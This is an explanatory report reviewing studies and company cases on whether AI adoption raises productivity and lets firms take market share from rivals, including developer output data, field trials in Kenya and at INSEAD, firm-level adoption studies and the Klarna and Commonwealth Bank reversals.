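The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of that increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and those who started early had already been much more productive than their coworkers. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

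The study's main estimate is that AI raised developers' output by 46 percent. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, which is about $19 per pull request. The study doesn't measure what the added code was worth, and whether the spending was a good investment depends on what customers paid for the new features.

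The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger gain. But startups have only new code, so if the pattern holds elsewhere, AI could help new software companies more than established ones. Selection would then appear mostly as new firms entering the market.

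This company also relaxed its checks. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests that any colleague reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. When people did review a change, they approved it without comment more often than before.

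This is evidence for the step in Hendrycks's scenario where companies stop checking what AI produces. By the end, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer, and AI had written about 90 percent of them by the company's own labels. The developer who submitted a change may have read it, so these changes weren't necessarily at the level where AI acts alone. The company reversed changes no more often than before, which suggests that dropping the reviews did no immediate harm, though the reversal rate doesn't include defects nobody has noticed yet.

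The decline in review may be less widespread than this company's experience suggests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no detectable AI use. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among programmers the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 percent. It had been about 50 percent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so part of the difference between these programmers and others predates agents.

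### More code but not more users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to the release of finished software. The researchers matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, but the two groups' activity had followed similar trends beforehand.

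The researchers found smaller gains at each step from writing code to releasing software. Developers who used every type of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work by themselves, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180 percent more *commits* (bundles of related changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software.

They explain this by *bottlenecks*, steps that people still do at their old speed, such as reviewing the code, deciding what to build and preparing the release. The researchers use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well AI's output can replace this human effort. It is zero if AI's output can't replace the effort at all, and they estimate a low value of 0.25.

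A simplified version of their model shows what such a number implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into turning it into software, both starting at 1 and equally important:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, and getting much more software after that requires changing the human steps.

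A company could hire more reviewers, or it could let AI do the reviewing, as the company in He and colleagues' study mostly did. This is the best support in the productivity studies for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that strict oversight puts a firm at a disadvantage, because the more code AI can write, the more output a company gives up by having people read it all. But Demirer and colleagues didn't compare companies that kept human review with companies that dropped it, and a review that prevents an expensive failure may be worth the delay.

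The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers studied, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of them. MIT Sloan describes the same result as more releases without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

More new apps are being released, but as a group they get about as much use as earlier ones did, and a growing proportion have almost no users. If apps built with AI were taking customers from established apps, total use of new apps should have risen. This is some evidence that AI coding tools have not yet helped newcomers displace established firms. However, three months may be too short for a good app to attract users, and the data leave out software that businesses buy for internal use.

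### Kenyan businesses with an AI adviser

Trials that randomize whole firms can measure AI's effect on profit. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food restaurants and internet cafés, and most were a year or two old.

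The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. It typically replied with three to five suggestions and explained how to carry them out. The other 318 owners received a guide to running a small business, so that both groups got some help, but almost nobody seems to have used the guide. The researchers surveyed every owner three times before handing out the assistant and four times over about the next two months. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index.

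On average, the AI assistant made no detectable difference. But the researchers had planned in advance to split the owners by how well their businesses were doing before the trial. Owners with the assistant did about 8 percent worse than those without it in the weaker half, and about 15 percent better in the stronger half. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent and a gain of over 15 percent. The loss is more certain, because the range of plausible values for the gain just includes zero.

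Otis and colleagues found little sign that the difference arose because stronger owners asked better questions. Stronger and weaker owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and received similar advice. A computer model did no better than guessing at telling the two groups apart by their questions.

Stronger and weaker owners followed different advice. Weaker owners with the assistant were more likely to mention cutting prices or buying advertising than weaker owners without it, and such changes lose money if they don't bring in enough customers. Stronger owners picked suggestions that fitted their own business. One found other sources of power during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories at an internet café. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access".

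The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results, partly by comparing the words owners used to describe their changes, so it is less certain than the planned comparison. It fits the difference from the earlier task studies. A support agent helping one customer has to judge one suggested reply, whereas these owners received an average of about two dozen suggestions, on topics from crop pests to debt, and had to decide which few to try.

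The trial is evidence that AI can widen the gap between firms. If a strong business and a weak one started with equal sales and the estimates applied to both, the strong one would end up with about 25 percent more sales. But the market would be selecting for the owner's judgment rather than for reliance on AI, because both businesses would have used the assistant about equally.

The result doesn't settle whether these owners should have delegated more. Stronger owners seem to have gained by turning down bad suggestions, which is a reason to keep a person in charge. But weaker owners chose badly from much the same suggestions, and software might have chosen better for them. The trial didn't test this, since every owner made the final decision. It also used GPT-4, a much weaker system than those firms can use now.

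The Kenyan study also can't show whether the stronger businesses took sales from competitors. The participants were scattered across a country of more than 50 million people, so most of them can't have competed with one another, and the researchers didn't survey the participants' local competitors. Otis and colleagues note in an online appendix that the results might change if AI were common in Kenya. Many firms might improve in the same way and compete harder on price, which would lower their profits, or good practices might spread and benefit everyone.

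### Startups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production*, by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports the trial that comes closest to supporting the competitive argument. The participants were 515 startups from around the world in an online training program run by the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a trial in which every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random half also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the other half attended ordinary workshops on entrepreneurship. The researchers were testing what they call the *mapping problem*, the difficulty of discovering where in a business AI is useful.

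The startups that studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other group, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment, while their demand for workers stayed the same.

These are very large effects for a program that lasted about ten weeks, but the near doubling of average revenue doesn't describe the typical startup. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Only about a third of the startups had any revenue at the start, according to a summary of the paper, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, so a few successes could raise the average a lot.

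Higher revenue also does not necessarily mean higher profit. Each startup had about $25,000 in credits and partner tools, according to the same summary, so the firms that used AI most had much of their costs covered. A company without free credits might find that some of the extra uses are not worth paying for.

Even so, the trial avoids a problem with the surveys, which is that successful firms may use more AI because they can afford it. The startups that learned to use AI more widely were chosen at random, so the trial is good evidence that wider use can cause growth, at least among young firms with few established routines.

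Some of the startups delegated a lot to AI. One field services company replaced a chain of work, from dispatching to bookkeeping and debt collection, with a series of AI modules. Another used AI to classify jobs, check compliance and price its bids, and grew from no revenue to $40,000 during the program. These resemble small versions of BCG's company without employees, but the researchers picked these examples. The trial randomized what founders learned and didn't tell them how much to delegate, so the startups that grew fastest may have been the ones that let AI decide most or the ones whose founders understood their customers best.

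There is also reason to doubt that the advantage would last. The summary describes the lessons as a 60-minute workshop each week, and if about ten hours of case studies can nearly double average revenue, a rival can presumably buy the same lessons. The advantage would persist only if firms that start early learn things that others can't easily copy, or win customers who stay.

Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favor companies that depend less on people, and gains in investment were indeed largest among the top startups. But the lower demand for investment also makes firms less dependent on investors' preferences. Cheaper entry could help AI-reliant firms multiply, but it could equally fill each market with similar firms, none of which grows large.

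The trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), includes a plan to check whether each startup was still operating six months after the program. This would measure survival directly, but the working paper came out in March 2026, before the six months were up. The registration lists no outcomes for the startups' competitors, so even the survival results won't show which firms lost customers to the startups.

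### When lower costs change market shares

Even a perfect estimate of AI's benefits isn't enough to predict market share. Suppose two parcel companies, Ash and Birch, each deliver 1,000 parcels a day at a cost of $10 per parcel and charge $11. An AI tool then lowers costs by 10 percent for any company that uses it well.

| | Before AI | Both use it well | Only Ash does, same price | Only Ash does, lower price |
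|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's cost and price | $10, $11 | $9, $9.90 | $9, $11 | $9, $10.50 |
| Birch's cost and price | $10, $11 | $9, $9.90 | $10, $11 | $10, $11 |
| Ash's market share | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Ash's daily profit | $1,000 | $900 | $2,000 | $2,100 |
| Birch's daily profit | $1,000 | $900 | $1,000 | $600 |

If both companies use the tool well, competition pushes their prices down by 10 percent too. Neither gains any market share, and both earn slightly less than before, because customers get the benefit. AI has made both companies more productive without the market selecting either one.

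They still can't safely give up the tool, because a company with the old costs would lose 10 cents on each parcel it delivered for $9.90. But they need only the cost saving to compete. If managers can approve the tool's decisions cheaply, Birch can keep its managers and still match Ash.

If only Ash can use the tool well, the outcome depends on the price Ash sets. If it keeps its price, its profit doubles and Birch loses nothing. If it charges $10.50 and attracts 400 of Birch's parcels, it earns a little more than it would at the old price, while Birch's profit falls by 40 percent. Only this last case involves business stealing. A randomized trial inside Ash would find the same 10 percent saving in all three cases.

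The trials suggest that one firm might use an AI tool better than another because its owner is better at judging AI's advice, as in Kenya, because its founders have seen how other companies use AI, or because its code is newer. None of these advantages requires the firm to let AI make more of its decisions, although a firm that finds more uses for AI has more opportunities to do so.

Studies that measure sales instead of costs have the same limitation. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025) ran randomized trials of AI on an online retail platform with millions of users and products, and measured the effect on sales over a short period. Only sales figures from competing retailers could show whether any gain came at those retailers' expense.

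### Varying delegation and watching rivals

The randomized studies show that AI can cause benefits, including higher revenue for some firms. But nearly all of them vary whether people have AI or how much they know about it, and people make the decisions in both groups. The car parts retailer's experiment with its stocking software did vary who made the final decision, but measured only the retailer's own profits.

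A trial could vary how much companies delegate to software and also track their rivals. Researchers might choose 90 cities, each with several parcel companies. In 30 cities, one company would get software that sets prices and routes by itself. In another 30, one company would get the same software, but a manager would have to approve each change. Companies in the remaining 30 would get no software. Comparing the companies with the software across the first two groups would show the effect of delegation. Comparing their competitors' sales with sales in the cities without the software would show how much of any growth came at those competitors' expense.

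The researchers would also have to wait longer to see which firms close. Results from the Kenyan trial and the startup trial each cover only about ten weeks, and a parcel company with some savings can lose money for much longer than that before it closes.

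## Whether AI-using firms grow at their rivals' expense

Economists have begun to track firms' sales and employment in the years after they start using AI. These studies bear more directly on the competitive argument than a survey or a ten-week trial, because sales and employment figures don't depend on what managers believe about AI. But the firms weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so it is harder to tell what caused any growth.

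Four studies from 2026 cover different groups of firms. Jonathan Rice of the Central Bank of Ireland and Giulia Maria Guerrini of the European Central Bank follow listed companies around the world in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, slides they presented at a Bank of Finland conference in June. *AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, covers listed American companies that file patents. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, matches the spending records of Ramp's customers with employment records from the data company Revelio Labs. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, by Yu, Fleming and colleagues, covers the largest American companies.

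| Study | What counts as using AI | Main outcomes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Guerrini | Describing AI use on earnings calls two quarters in a row | Growth in revenue and employment | Similar companies in the same sector that never adopted |
| Acharya and colleagues | Installing a machine learning product at any site | Patents, productivity, market value | Companies that hadn't adopted yet |
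| Kharazian and colleagues | Spending at least $100 a month on AI for three months | Employment | Later adopters with similar AI spending |
| Yu and colleagues | A score from 1 to 5, based on the annual report | Profit margin, market value, revenue per employee | The same company in other years, and other companies in the same year |

Some of the comparison firms probably compete with the adopters, but none of the studies identifies which. The studies also measure AI use rather than delegation to AI. In Rice and Guerrini's data, a freight company that uses AI to improve the flow of goods through its network counts the same as a health company that tracks how many of its engineers use AI tools.

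### Fast-growing firms adopt more

Suppose a country has 200 parcel companies. Half are growing by 10 percent a year and half by 2 percent. A new AI tool has no effect on growth, but 75 of the fast-growing companies buy it, because they have money to spend, and only 25 of the slow-growing ones do. The 100 buyers then grow by an average of 8 percent a year and the other 100 companies by 4 percent. Someone who compared the two groups would find that AI users grow twice as fast, even though the tool did not cause the difference.

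Real adopters differ from other firms in much the same way. Among Ramp's customers, the firms that went on to spend the most on AI per employee had typically grown by 8.9 percent in the year before they adopted it. Lighter spenders had grown by 5.4 percent, and firms that never adopted AI by 1.6 percent. Venture capitalists had backed 34 percent of the adopters but less than 10 percent of the rest. Rice and Guerrini also found that adopters were already larger and growing faster.

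Differences that existed before adoption can also hide a change. In an earlier version of their study, Rice and Guerrini found no effect on employment when they compared adopters with all other companies. When they matched each adopter with a similar company, employment growth was 1.1 percentage points a year lower among adopters. The first comparison apparently missed this slowdown because adopters had already been growing faster than other companies.

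Economists often account for prior differences with an *event study*, which subtracts the change at comparison firms from the change at adopters, as He and colleagues did with programmers. This method correctly estimates zero effect for the 200 parcel companies, because the buyers were growing by 8 percent both before and after they bought the tool.

An event study can't isolate the effect of AI if something else that affects growth changes at the same time. Suppose that Ash and Birch have both grown by 2 percent a year for a decade. Ash then signs a contract to start delivering for a supermarket chain in the spring, and buys AI software over the winter to prepare. Ash's growth jumps while Birch's doesn't. Because the two firms had grown at the same rate until then, a researcher using an event study would attribute the contract's effect to the software.

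### Growth before ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini consider *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, by Babina and colleagues (2024), the most comprehensive study of the earlier period. They report that the study uses 535 million résumés to measure firms' investment in AI by their employees' skills. Between 2010 and 2018, sales, employment and market value grew faster at firms that invested in AI. These firms also registered more trademarks and product patents, but their sales per worker didn't rise.

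These firms seem to have grown by developing new products rather than cutting costs. This differs from Hendrycks's power loom, which beats the hand loom by making the same cloth more cheaply. A new product doesn't necessarily take a rival's customers, though. The growth was greater at firms that were already big, as Agyekum notes in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), so AI may have helped them pull further ahead. But a firm could score highly on this measure just by hiring AI specialists, without handing any decisions to software.

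Babina and colleagues addressed prior differences between firms with an *instrument*, something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but doesn't otherwise affect its growth. They used each firm's access to AI talent from universities. Acharya and colleagues borrowed the idea and measured each firm's ties to universities through its hiring as of 2010. A firm's growth in 2018 can't have influenced where it recruited eight years earlier, so this method addresses the problem that success may lead to AI use.

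Universities with strong AI departments usually also train good programmers, so a company that had been hiring those programmers since 2010 might have grown faster even if it had never used AI. Acharya and colleagues reduce this problem by accounting for ties to the ten top-ranked universities, but a university can be excellent at computer science without being in the top ten overall.

Rice and Guerrini find a much less favorable result for adopters before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Until then, adopters' revenue grew about 1.75 percentage points a year more slowly than that of matched companies, with no clear difference in employment. The researchers explain this with the *productivity J-curve*, the idea that a new technology lowers measured productivity at first, while firms spend on data, training and reorganization, and raises it later. The two studies cover different companies and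 mostly different years, and one counts AI skills while the other counts statements to investors. They give no consistent answer about whether early users of AI outgrew other firms.

### Growth since ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini's revenue figures come closest, of the outcomes in these studies, to measuring a change in market share, because they compare each adopter with a similar company in the same broad sector. If adopters were winning customers from such companies, the adopters' revenue should grow faster.

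Since late 2022, adopters' revenue has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than that of matched companies, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The plausible range runs from about 0.9 points slower to 2.4 points faster. Even at 2.4 points faster, an adopter would need 29 years to become twice as large as a rival that started at the same size.

Employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched companies, and adopters' revenue per employee may have grown faster. Rice and Guerrini see this as an early sign that generative AI is replacing labor. But the estimate for the years before ChatGPT was also slightly negative, and the difference between the two estimates is well within their margins of error.

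Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that a company may already have been planning to restructure when it began to talk about AI. A chief executive who has decided to cut jobs has a reason to mention AI to investors. Interest rates also rose after 2022, and technology companies went through a downturn, so some of the slowdown in hiring may have nothing to do with AI.

Kharazian and colleagues find the opposite pattern for employment among a very different group of companies. They studied 21,559 American firms, of which 5,633 began to spend steadily on AI. They divided these adopters by spending per employee in the first three months. The top third averaged about $34 a month per employee and the rest less than $3.

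Over the two years after adoption, employment at the heavy spenders was on average 10 percent higher than at similar firms that hadn't yet adopted AI. The gap widened with time, to about 21 percent after a year and 32 percent after 18 months. The light spenders showed no significant change.

If AI caused this growth, few investments have paid off as well as this one, at about $400 a year per employee. It seems more likely that heavy spending on AI is partly a sign that a company is about to expand. A startup that has just raised money will probably buy more software and hire more people, whether or not the software makes its workers more productive.

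The researchers compare early adopters with later ones because both groups are the kind of firm that adopts AI. This removes much of the difference between adopters and other firms, but it doesn't account for when companies raise money. In 3 of the 11 months they checked before adoption, heavy spenders' employment already differed significantly from the comparison firms'. The result is clearer in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. Heavy spenders there grew by 13 percent and showed no such differences beforehand. No other sector showed a significant gain.

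Ramp processes companies' card payments and bills, so it has an interest in businesses spending more. Its customers also aren't typical businesses. Before they adopted AI, the heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees and paid an average salary of about $126,000, and nearly two-thirds were in technology, finance or professional services.

Employment is also a poor measure of market share, especially for young companies. A startup can hire with its investors' money before it has many customers, and it may close without taking a sale from a rival. The study has no data on revenue or competitors.

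The two employment results may both be right, because a small software company and a listed manufacturer may respond to AI differently. If small companies that use AI heavily are expanding while large adopters hire more slowly, that would fit the INSEAD trial, in which young firms gained revenue after learning where to use AI, and it could be an early stage of selection. But the heavy spenders in Ramp's data don't look much like BCG's company without employees, because they increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent.

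### Whether firms without AI became less productive

Acharya and colleagues report the result that looks most like evidence of harm to other firms. In their slides, they write that AI raised productivity by 8.87 percent among adopters, while productivity fell by 0.7 percent among non-adopters.

The sample contains 2,600 companies from 2011 to 2021, of which 518 installed AI products in that period, mostly tools for building machine learning systems, such as TensorFlow. The researchers measured productivity as the value a company adds beyond what its labor and capital would predict. Because this value is in money, a company that loses customers can appear less productive even if its staff work as efficiently as before.

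The 8.87 percent is the productivity gap that opened between adopters and non-adopters. If non-adopters' productivity fell by 0.7 percent, adopters' productivity rose by about 8.1 percent. The slides describe the whole gap as an increase among adopters, but their estimate for the wider economy accounts for the change among non-adopters.

The 0.7 percent figure is an average over three years. The researchers grouped adopters by the year they installed AI, gave each group a set of comparison firms that hadn't adopted yet, and estimated how the comparison firms' productivity changed after the group's adoption date. It was 0.9 percent lower after one year, 0.7 percent lower after two and 0.5 percent lower after three.

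This is weak evidence of business stealing, because the comparison firms may not sell to the same customers as the adopters. The sample includes both drug companies and transportation companies, so a drug company that becomes less productive after a freight company adopts AI can contribute to the 0.7 percent figure.

The comparisons also overlap, because a company that never adopts AI can serve as a comparison firm for several groups. Its 2017 productivity counts both as "after" for companies that adopted in 2015 and as "before" for companies that adopted in 2019. Some of the 0.7 percent may therefore reflect which firms and years happened to enter each comparison.

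The pattern over time doesn't suggest business stealing either. Other firms' losses shrank by almost half in two years, when they should have grown if adopters were steadily taking customers. The non-adopters' employment and capital didn't fall. Even if the whole decline came from lost customers, it would be small, at about a tenth of what the adopters gained, according to the slides.

Two checks on patents also give reason for caution about the gain for adopters. When the researchers applied the instrument to patents, the estimate implied that adopting AI multiplies the number of patents a company files by more than 400, which can't be right. They also ran a *placebo test*, treating some firms that never used AI as if they had adopted it. The test should have found no effect, but it found that these firms filed about 19 percent fewer patents, a statistically significant result about as large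 as the real adopters' increase. The main productivity estimate uses a similar design, so its margin of error may be too narrow.

According to the slides, the study doesn't examine *spillovers*, meaning effects on firms that didn't adopt AI. The 0.7 percent figure is therefore a step in a calculation about the whole economy, and the researchers don't present it as evidence that adopters harmed their competitors.

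### What investors pay for AI users

Share prices depend on what investors expect a company to earn. If investors expect AI-reliant firms to take over their markets, they should pay more for those firms' shares. Market value could therefore show a shift before revenue does, though investors may be wrong about it.

Yu and colleagues looked for such a link among 510 companies from 2016 to 2025. They had a language model score the companies on what each annual report said about AI. A score of 1 means the report describes no current use of AI, and a 5 means AI is central to the company's strategy and "deeply embedded across business functions and operations". In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored a 5.

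A company can earn the highest score, which sounds close to AI reliance, by selling to the AI industry. Amphenol, which makes electrical connectors, rose from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, most likely because it sells parts for AI data centers. Apple scored 1 every year, although its phones have used AI for a long time. The score measures how companies describe themselves to investors, which may differ from how much they rely on AI, and the law against misleading statements only partly solves this problem.

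The study uses Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. Technology companies that scored 5 were worth about 15 percent more by this measure than those that scored 1. But the premium disappeared when the researchers compared companies only with others in the same sector and year. Investors seem to have paid more for technology companies in general during the AI boom, without favoring the ones that used AI most.

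Outside technology, companies that reached the highest score were worth less than when they scored 1. Much of this drop came from Align Technology, a dental company, and Paycom, a payroll software company, which lost value for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. Yu and colleagues also suspect that causation partly runs the other way, and that highly valued companies are more likely to adopt AI.

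Acharya and colleagues found that adopters' market value rose relative to their assets in the years before ChatGPT, but the increase was about 40 percent smaller three years after adoption than one year after. Investors may have been too optimistic at first, or rivals may have caught up.

Profits give the competitive argument more support. Outside technology, net profit margins were about 13 percentage points higher at companies with a score of 5 than at those with a score of 1. Companies that were only testing AI had margins nearly 3 points lower than those with a score of 1. But only 19 companies outside technology had the highest score, and profitable companies can more easily afford ambitious AI projects. Yu and colleagues found no gain in revenue per employee, and they say their results don't show what AI caused.

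Higher margins also don't imply that a rival lost business. In Assad and colleagues' study of German gas stations, margins rose most when two competing stations both used pricing software, and neither had to take customers from the other.

### The same gap in three different markets

Comparing adopters with other firms can't by itself measure business stealing, because the method assumes that AI didn't affect the other firms, which is false if adopters took their customers.

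Suppose that Ash and Birch each deliver 1,000 parcels a day, and that Ash adopts AI. A year later, the researchers find that Ash has done better than Birch by 100 parcels a day. That gap could arise in at least three ways:

| What happened | Ash | Birch | Gap | Both companies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash attracted new customers | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Ash took customers from Birch | 1,050 | 950 | 100 | 2,000 |
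| Birch lost customers after a strike | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,900 |

Only the middle row involves business stealing. The gap in that row is twice Ash's actual growth, because each parcel that moves counts once as Ash's gain and again as Birch's loss. Matching adopters with more similar companies would make this problem worse, because those companies are more likely to be direct competitors.

The total in the last column helps separate the three cases. When AI users grow, at least some of the growth is new if their whole industry grows too, but it probably came from their rivals if the industry doesn't. Economists have made similar comparisons for industrial robots by looking at employment at competitors of the firms that bought them.

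Agyekum proposes to apply this reasoning to generative AI. One of the paper's four hypotheses is that part of the measured gain at individual firms reflects "business stealing from less exposed rivals", meaning rivals that spend less of their payroll on jobs that generative AI could help with. If so, an industry as a whole should gain less than the gains at individual firms suggest.

The same hypothesis covers replacing workers, which could raise a firm's output per worker without making the firm grow. Suppose Ash dismisses half its dispatchers and pays a software company for the same work. Its revenue per employee rises, but it may deliver no more parcels than before and take no deliveries from Birch. A test therefore has to measure total sales or value added as well as productivity per worker.

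So far, Agyekum has tested the methods only on 20,000 simulated Canadian firms, using an effect of AI chosen in advance to check whether the methods can recover it. Agyekum states that the results "are not estimates of the effect of AI on Canadian firms". Most of the validation concerns a different question, whether the benefits of AI diminish as firms use more of it.

Testing a method on simulated data is sensible because no one knows the right answer in real data. The next step is to apply the method to Statistics Canada's business records, which link each firm's revenue and payroll to its workers' occupations and, for some firms, to survey answers about AI use. Researchers could use these records to find out whether industries where firms use a lot of AI are growing, or whether sales are only moving between the firms in them.

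### Closures and concentration

None of these studies shows whether firms fail because they keep people in charge instead of delegating to AI, and most of the studies would have trouble detecting closures at all.

Ramp's data include a company only in months when it has at least five employees and spends at least $5,000 through Ramp. A company that invests heavily in AI and fails therefore disappears from the averages instead of lowering them. Failed firms in the comparison group disappear too, so the missing closures could make AI look either better or worse than it is.

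The S&P 500 study probably leaves out many companies that did badly. Its sample has only 510 companies over ten years, although companies join and leave the index every year. The study also scores Airbnb from 2020, three years before Airbnb joined the index. This suggests that the researchers mostly took recent members and traced them backward. If so, the sample would omit a company that lost its market to an AI-reliant rival in 2019 and dropped out of the index.

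New firms are mostly missing too, because three of the four studies include only companies listed on a stock exchange. By the time a company lists, it has usually survived the years when young companies are most likely to fail. These studies could therefore miss most of the selection through entry.

Rice and Guerrini warn that AI could accelerate market concentration, because employment growth slowed clearly at mid-sized adopters but not at the largest, which kept hiring at about the same rate as similar companies. Their revenue figures don't support this warning. Over the whole study period, revenue at the largest adopters grew 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than at matched companies that hadn't adopted AI, so there is no sign that the adopters were taking those companies' sales.

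## Company cases of heavy reliance on AI and of reversal

The history of a single company can sometimes explain why it handed work to AI or later took it back, which studies of thousands of firms rarely do. It can also show that something is possible. If one shop made a steady profit under an AI manager, for example, that would show that AI can manage a shop. But it wouldn't show how many such shops fail, or whether this one would have earned more under a human manager.

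Published cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 200 companies replace half their call center staff with AI, and that this makes no difference to profit. For other reasons, profits rise at 100 companies and fall at the other 100. If 60 of the companies with rising profits announce their results but only 5 of those with falling profits do, about 92 percent of the published cases will look like successes.

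Companies also choose which changes to credit to AI. A chief executive who cuts jobs because sales are weak can tell investors that AI made the jobs unnecessary, and few outsiders can check the claim. Even honest companies seldom report results from a similar branch that kept its staff.

Journalists have a different bias, because a reversal by a company that boasted about AI makes a better story than an uneventful success. Fortune (2025) calls such disappointments common and cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. But a project can fall short of that return and still be worth keeping, so the survey doesn't measure how many companies gave work back to people.

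### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is probably the best-known example of a company that automated work with AI and later reversed course. In February 2024, it said an AI assistant running on OpenAI's models was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. According to Gizmodo, Klarna also claimed AI was handling two-thirds of its customer service conversations.

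Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company didn't replace people who left. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to cut it to 2,000. Gizmodo later exaggerated the case, writing that he boasted of having already cut the workforce from 3,800 to 2,000.

Klarna had a reason to impress investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In February, it reportedly wanted a valuation of $20 billion (Fortune, 2024). By December, it had used an AI-generated version of Siemiatkowski to present its results, which he said he did to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs (Fortune, 2024).

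The company was already recovering before it introduced the assistant. In 2023, its revenue rose 22 percent and its losses shrank by 76 percent. Someone who looked only at the 2024 results could easily have credited AI with an improvement that had begun earlier.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the AI approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again. He wanted customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want".

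The reversal was only partial. Six months later, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved the company $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). He also said he didn't believe hiring was the right approach at that point. Klarna is therefore also an example of heavy automation that has lasted at least 21 months.

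It is less clear whether the assistant's role has grown. The rise from 700 to 850 is about 21 percent, but Klarna's revenue grew 26 percent in the last year of that period alone. If customers' questions increased as fast as revenue, the assistant may now be answering a smaller share of them.

Klarna's results since then have been mixed. Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1,009 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 12 percent from a year earlier, and a net loss of $65 million, $30 million smaller than the year before. *Klarna-Aktie* (2026) reported that the company's shares had lost about two-thirds of their value since it listed at $40 in September 2025.

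The company attributes much of the improvement to things other than customer service, including smaller provisions for bad loans. It set aside 0.56 percent of the value of purchases to cover them, down from 0.72 percent. On $36.1 billion of purchases, that difference comes to about $58 million in one quarter, almost as much as the entire saving Siemiatkowski had credited to the assistant. Klarna says it set aside less because it made better decisions about whom to lend to and transferred more loans to other investors. Software may well make some of those lending decisions, but Klarna doesn't credit AI in the announcement.

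Klarna may have taken business from rivals, but there is no sign that it did so by delegating more work to AI. The number of merchants offering Klarna grew by 59 percent, mainly because large payment companies began to include it by default. A shopper who sees Klarna at the checkout probably doesn't know whether a person or an AI would answer a complaint.

Klarna also seems to have brought people back cheaply. CXM's *Klarna rethinks AI push, rehires humans after automation stumbles* describes a plan to rely less on outside call centers and build a flexible workforce that logs in from home, which Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type" model. Klarna could therefore add people gradually while the assistant kept working. Customer service seems to be an easy place to take work back from AI, although Hendrycks expects companies to find this hard.

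### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank's case is unusually well documented because the bank reversed itself within weeks and outsiders tested its claims. In late July 2025, the bank said it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because it had introduced a voice bot to sort incoming calls. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Members told the Finance Sector Union that calls weren't falling, and the union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then conceded that workloads had risen. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025) reports that managers had been scheduling overtime. In an August 21 statement quoted by the Cootamundra Herald, the bank said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologized and let the employees choose whether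 to stay, move to another job at the bank or leave.

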